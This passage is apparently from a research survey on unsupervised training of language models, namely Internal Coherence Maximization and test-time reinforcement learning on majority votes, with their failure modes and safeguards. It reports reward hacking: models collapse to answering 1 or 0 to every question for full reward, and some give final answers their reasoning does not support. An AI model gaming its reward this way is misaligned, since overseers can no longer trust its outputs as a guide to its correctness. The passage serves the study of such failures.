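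Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of where the right answers come from. They define the *coherence* of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability under a language model, predicting each answer from those before it. ICM uses a related quantity, in which each label is predicted from all the others. Qiu and colleagues consider a learner that has a few correct labels and avoids overfitting them by preferring probable sets of answers. They prove that a guaranteed minimum accuracy is highest when those probabilities come from the best available approximation to the process that generated the true answers. For language tasks, they take this to be a pretrained model. On this account, the human text that the model learned from is an outside signal for ICM. The theorem gives no reason to trust coherence where that text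 is systematically wrong.

### What the 2026 tests found

Some of ICM's success came from easy benchmarks. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, early 2026) compared ICM with methods that need much less compute. They measured how much each method closed the performance gap between a model prompted with no examples and one prompted with many correctly labeled examples. A few examples with *random* labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap, probably because they showed the model what kind of task it faced. Using the model's own predictions as the next round's examples, and repairing contradictions between rounds, closed 83% to 100%.

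They also found that the consistency check for TruthfulQA used the correct labels, since it required two answers to the same question to get the same label exactly when their true labels matched. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the wrong answers include London, Rome and Moscow. A model that recognizes one of these as wrong can then label the others correctly without knowing anything about them. The 90.9% figure therefore overstates what consistency achieved without outside help.

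Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results with the published code, even after confirming the settings with its creators. On the chatbot comparisons, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labeled all 256 examples. Someone with correct labels could stop the search when accuracy peaked, but the method is meant for cases where nobody has them.

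*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) later reported harder tests. These covered CCS, several other probes and, in place of ICM, the less compute-intensive method of feeding predictions back as examples. Adding a character's agreement to one of two mathematics solutions, chosen at random, lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the tense of a solution lowered accuracy by less than 2 points for most methods, presumably because tense is less salient to the model.

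One test asked for the factual accuracy of statements by politicians. Almost every method produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts. The exceptions were probes that combined many directions of variation, and these did not help reliably on other data. Another test mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer. The methods were often as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics, when they should have been less confident. The researchers' summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that feeding predictions back as examples ended with every liberal opinion marked correct. Those labels are coherent, but they show the same kind of failure as the probes that learned Alice's opinion.

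Canavan and colleagues also restored some outside signal by training a probe on easy questions with known answers, such as which of two numbers is larger, and applying it to harder ones. They tested how well it ranked safe computer commands above malicious ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter language model, better than any other method given few or no malicious examples, but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model. Combining the easy labels with the CCS loss sometimes helped, but not reliably. In real use, nobody would have correct labels for the hard questions, so a method that had learned the wrong feature could go unnoticed until it caused serious harm.

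## Can agreement among a language model's own answers replace a reward?

Internal Coherence Maximization searches for labels that fit together and then trains a language model on them. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) instead uses agreement among the model's own answers as the reward and recomputes it at every update.

Language models usually learn to reason by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. The model writes several solutions, and a program rewards each one whose final answer matches the answer key. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the key with a vote among the model's own answers. The model writes 64 solutions to each question, and the most common final answer becomes the label. The program then takes 32 of the solutions and gives each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. The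 update, usually GRPO, makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. The model trains on the test questions without their correct answers.

DQN's targets also depend on its own predictions, but they include a score that the network can't alter. In TTRL, the model produces both the answers and the label. If it gives the same answer every time, every solution gets a reward of 1, whatever the question.

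### What a vote does to one question

Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability 0.40, the right answer with probability 0.35, and various other answers the rest of the time. Suppose also that each update finds the policy with the highest reward after subtracting a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the current policy. The solution multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 1, the winner's probability is multiplied by e, or about 2.718, which gives 1.087. The total is then 1.687, and dividing by it gives the first update in the table:

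| | Wrong answer | Right answer | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| After 1 update | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| After 2 updates | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| After 3 updates | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

If the right answer had started at 0.40 and the wrong one at 0.35, the right answer would have risen to 0.93. The update has no information about which answer is correct, so it strengthens whichever one is ahead.

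*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1. The theorem treats one question in isolation and assumes that the reward always goes to the answer that was most likely at the start and that training keeps following the gradient of the objective.

When each vote uses 64 samples, the wrong answer in the example wins about 68% of votes, and the right answer wins most of the rest. With 1,000 samples per vote, the wrong answer wins about 97%. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) gives the general rule that more samples make the vote's error rate fall exponentially if the right answer is the most likely one, but make the wrong result more stable if a wrong answer is the most likely.

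### The gains

Zuo and colleagues trained models separately on each of four tests. AIME 2024 and AMC are school mathematics competitions, MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. The table shows the percentage of single answers that were correct before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
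| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

On AMC, single answers from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B were right more than 20 percentage points more often than the original model's majority answers. If training had only made the model settle on its original majority answer to each question, it could have done no better than those majority answers. Training on one test also improved scores on the others. Something learned on one question must therefore have helped with different ones.

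Only part of this improvement is better mathematics. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score rose from 25.9% to 71.2% after training, while its average solution shrank from about 2,300 tokens to about 620. Before training, it had probably been losing many points by reaching the 3,072-token limit or failing to state a readable answer. On the hardest problems, its score rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%. Qwen models are also known to improve under rewards unrelated to correctness, so their results may exaggerate the vote's contribution.

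Zuo and colleagues found that on MATH-500, training on votes came close to training on the correct answers. The gap is wider on harder tests. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B both ways. On MATH-500 it scored 80.4% with votes and 90.8% with correct answers, while on AIME 2024 it scored 22.1% with votes and 62.7% with correct answers. The correct answers came from the test itself, so the model may have memorized some of them, and the true difference in ability is probably smaller.

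### The collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues applied nearly the same method to larger sets of questions and trained for longer. Trained on 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did about as well on new tests as when it was trained with the correct answers. With DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 problems, its accuracy on new tests rose for 400 to 600 updates and then fell sharply, at about the same time as the training reward jumped. After 1,200 updates, the model responded to every question with a few incoherent tokens and the answer 1. The MATH run also collapsed when training continued for more than two passes through the problems.

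Always answering 1 is a degenerate solution that earns full reward, just as a constant output satisfies SimSiam's objective perfectly.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on physics, chemistry and biology questions, with a reward that checked only whether its final answers agreed. Its accuracy improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 updates. By update 846 it was answering 0 to every question and earning full reward. The paper includes two responses in which the model still reasons correctly but gives 0 as its final answer. In one, it works out that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose. In the other, it derives the correct formula for the top speed of a wheel. The reward did not check whether the final answer followed from the reasoning.

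The theorem about a single question doesn't predict this kind of collapse. It allows the model to settle on a different answer for each question, and accuracy would then end up near that of the original votes. Because the model uses the same weights for every question, it can instead learn to give one answer to all of them, which is much less accurate. Both outcomes earn full reward. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on a large, hard set, a constant answer is easier to learn than the mathematics.

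Training on the 30 questions of AIME 2024 led to the milder outcome. The model came to give nearly the same answer every time it saw a given question, but accuracy stayed high. Once all the samples for a question agree, none has an above-average reward and the updates stop. With only 30 questions, this happened before the model found a shortcut that worked for all of them. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also reports that small datasets prevent collapse.

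### How wrong votes can still help

On AIME 2024, the majority vote among Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers was right only 37% of the time at first, but training on these votes raised the model's score. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to "lucky hits", in which a wrong vote still gives a solution the correct reward. Suppose the right answer is 7 and the vote picks 5. A solution that answers 12 gets a reward of 0, as it would have from the answer key. Early in training, the model's wrong answers were so scattered that 92% of individual rewards were correct.

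That figure overstates how good the rewards are. If the most common answer is wrong and 17% of the samples give it, while none gives the right answer, 83% of the rewards are correct, but every positive reward goes to a mistake. Yang, Xia and colleagues argue that lucky hits, as Zuo and colleagues call them, are a major reason why training converges too early. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, agreement among its answers rose much faster with rewards based on votes than with rewards based on correct labels, and accuracy leveled off once agreement reached its limit.

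Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer a better explanation, based on how an update combines many questions. Suppose a batch has 100 questions, and each pushes the weights one unit in a direction that improves reasoning in general. Suppose 25 of them also have wrong labels, each of which adds a sideways push of 4 units. If the sideways pushes point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and their sum is about 4 × √25 = 20 units, compared with 100 in the useful direction. With 10,000 questions and the same error rate, the figures are 200 and 10,000. But if the sideways pushes all point the same way, their sum is as large as the useful push, whatever the batch size.

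To see which case is closer to reality, the researchers recorded how each solution would change the weights. They then computed two updates from the same solutions, one using votes and one using correct answers. After they corrected for the random choice of questions, the two updates pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error, on all five models tested. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the update based on votes still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those questions.

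They then corrupted correct rewards in two ways and measured the direction of the update on a scale where 1 means the correct direction, 0 an unrelated one and −1 the opposite. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random left the score at about 1. Flipping the same share according to solution length reduced it to 0.29, and flipping 31% this way reduced it to −0.13, so errors that share a pattern do far more damage than random ones.

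Training on majority votes also corrected some wrong majorities. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest MATH-500 problems, none of which were in the training set. After 20 updates, the majority answer was correct on 13 of these, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would change. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* also reports that incorrect majority votes can improve reasoning.

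However, even if each update moves the model in the right direction, many updates on votes may not give the same result as training on correct answers. Across all of MATH-500, 20 updates on votes raised the accuracy of single answers by 23.7 percentage points, close to the 26.2 points from training on correct answers. But the accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 points from training on correct answers. Training on votes mostly taught the model to give on its first try the answer it would have reached by voting.

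### When does the method work?

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* describes rewards based on a model's own outputs as *sharpening* its initial distribution, which strengthens the preferences it already has. If so, training on these rewards should help when those preferences are mostly right and do harm when they aren't. Wilson and colleagues agree with this account for a single question, but argue that it doesn't explain training on many. In their view, the method can tolerate a high error rate if the errors are unrelated, but should fail on widely shared misconceptions.

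Rahman and colleagues emphasize the model's earlier training. In their experiments, only Qwen2.5-Math models, which had extra training on mathematical text, improved reliably with voting. The models that failed tended to give answers that their written reasoning didn't support, even when the answers were right. The Llama models generalized worse than the Qwen models even though they produced more varied solutions.

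The three sets of experiments tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct under different conditions and got seemingly conflicting results. Zuo and colleagues trained it on the MATH-500 test questions themselves, for ten passes, and raised its score from 43.9% to 61.6%. Wilson and colleagues measured a single update before any training and found that the model's votes pointed the update in the right direction. Rahman and colleagues trained it for hundreds of updates on 1,024 other problems and found that its performance on new ones got worse even as its training reward rose. These results can all be true if the votes are a useful guide at first and become a bad one as the model changes. There is a hint of this in Wilson and colleagues' data, where the errors over nine steps of a run with Qwen3-4B-Base added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

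The advice about repeating questions also conflicts. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied questions because errors can accumulate when questions repeat. Shafayat and colleagues found training most stable on 30 questions repeated many times. The two groups are concerned with different failures. Repeating a small set makes it harder for the model to settle on the same answer to every question, but it also gives wrong majority answers more chances to become permanent.

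### How much exploration prevents collapse

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how strongly training must encourage variety. Their main model covers one question with n possible answers. Each answer's reward is the probability that another sample agrees with it, and a term of strength c pulls all the answers towards equal probability. There are three regimes:

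- If c is below 1/n, almost every starting point leads to a policy dominated by the answer that was most likely at first.
- If c is above n/(4(n − 1)), all the answers end up equally likely.
- Between these values, the outcome depends on the starting point.

With ten answers (n = 10), the boundaries are 0.10 and about 0.28. In the middle regime, if one answer leads with probability M, below 1/2, and the others are equally likely, preventing collapse requires c above nM(1 − M)/(n − 1). This threshold is 0.18 when the leader starts at 0.2 and 0.27 when it starts at 0.4, so collapse is easier to prevent early. The boundaries also depend on the reward, and for a majority vote among 16 samples they are 0.36 and 0.77.

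Hwang and Hwang prove that an exploration bonus that treats all answers alike never changes their order. In the earlier example, the bonus could prevent collapse by keeping the right answer from disappearing, but the wrong answer would stay ahead unless the bonus were strong enough to make them equal.

On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a bonus for rare answers prevented collapse and made it more likely that at least one of 32 samples was right, but single answers were less accurate than with ordinary TTRL. The bonus is worthwhile if a person or program can pick out the correct sample. GRPO divides rewards by their spread within each group of samples, and a bonus added after this division had to be two to three times as strong as one added before it.

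### Which safeguards add outside information?

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence. Many proposed safeguards for voting limit how fast or how far the model can move towards agreement, but add no independent evidence.

A penalty for drifting from the original model is one example. In the worked example, a penalty of strength 1 would stop the wrong answer's probability at 0.64, still higher than the right answer's. Shafayat and colleagues used a penalty of 0.001, which in the same formula multiplies the winner's probability by e^1000, so it could hardly restrain the model. Yang, Xia and colleagues give less weight to questions on which the samples contain very few distinct answers. Together with a vote weighted by the model's confidence,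 this raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on three mathematics tests from 51.6% to 53.3%. Training on the correct answers gave 78.7%.

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a period in which the correct answer loses its majority and the reward becomes unreliable. Its method, TTRL-Guard, decides when to intervene by tracking the most common answer's share of the samples and how often that answer changes. But these measurements can't show whether a large, stable majority is right or wrong.

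*Co-rewarding* (2025) compares a model's answers to a question with its answers to a rephrased version. Accuracy stayed stable on three Qwen models trained this way, but fell sharply with ordinary voting. Rephrasing can reveal answers that depend on a question's wording, but a model that answers 0 to everything is still perfectly consistent across both versions. Since the method doesn't rule out this useless solution, its benefit must come from the path that training takes, as it does in SimSiam.

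Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on only the easiest third of DAPO, which they selected without labels by choosing the questions with the largest majorities. The model did not collapse in three passes and did about as well as one trained on correct answers to the whole set. The average reward soon settled at around 0.9, which left little to gain from further agreement. They caution that the model could still collapse with longer training.

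Another of their safeguards removes the incentive for a constant answer. The original model votes once on every question, and its votes serve as fixed labels for the rest of training. This resembles a target network that never receives a new copy of the weights. A model that always answers 1 earns a reward only on questions where the original vote was 1. Training was much more stable and reached about the same performance as with fresh votes. The model being trained can't alter the labels, but wrong ones are never corrected. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from a frozen model, though nearly as accurate as fresh ones, moved the model much less in the correct direction. The two findings are compatible because theirs concerns a single update and the earlier one concerns the final score.

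Some safeguards add outside information. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO dataset, with correct answers, and used it to decide when to stop training. Performance on this small sample peaked at about the same time as performance on the other tests, so it was enough to avoid the collapse. But the labels can't correct any votes, so they only preserve the gains already made.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an external tool to check solutions and adds that evidence to the vote, so a popular wrong answer can lose. The result of a calculation doesn't depend on how many samples agree with it. But a tool won't catch every error, because a model that misreads a question may run the wrong calculation and get the correct result for that calculation.

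Outside information can also come before the vote. *Learning on the Job* (2025) trains a model on problems chosen for their relevance to the test. With Qwen3-8B, this training worked better than voting on most tests, and training before voting gave the best results on all the mathematics tests.

Rahman and colleagues tried something similar with Llama-3.2-3B. Reinforcement learning on votes had failed with the standard instruction-trained version, so they started from the base model and trained it on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then trained it on worked solutions to about 43,500 problems, keeping only solutions with correct final answers. After this training, reinforcement learning on votes improved the model's scores on new problems. It didn't help when they used the same problems but left the reasoning out of the solutions.
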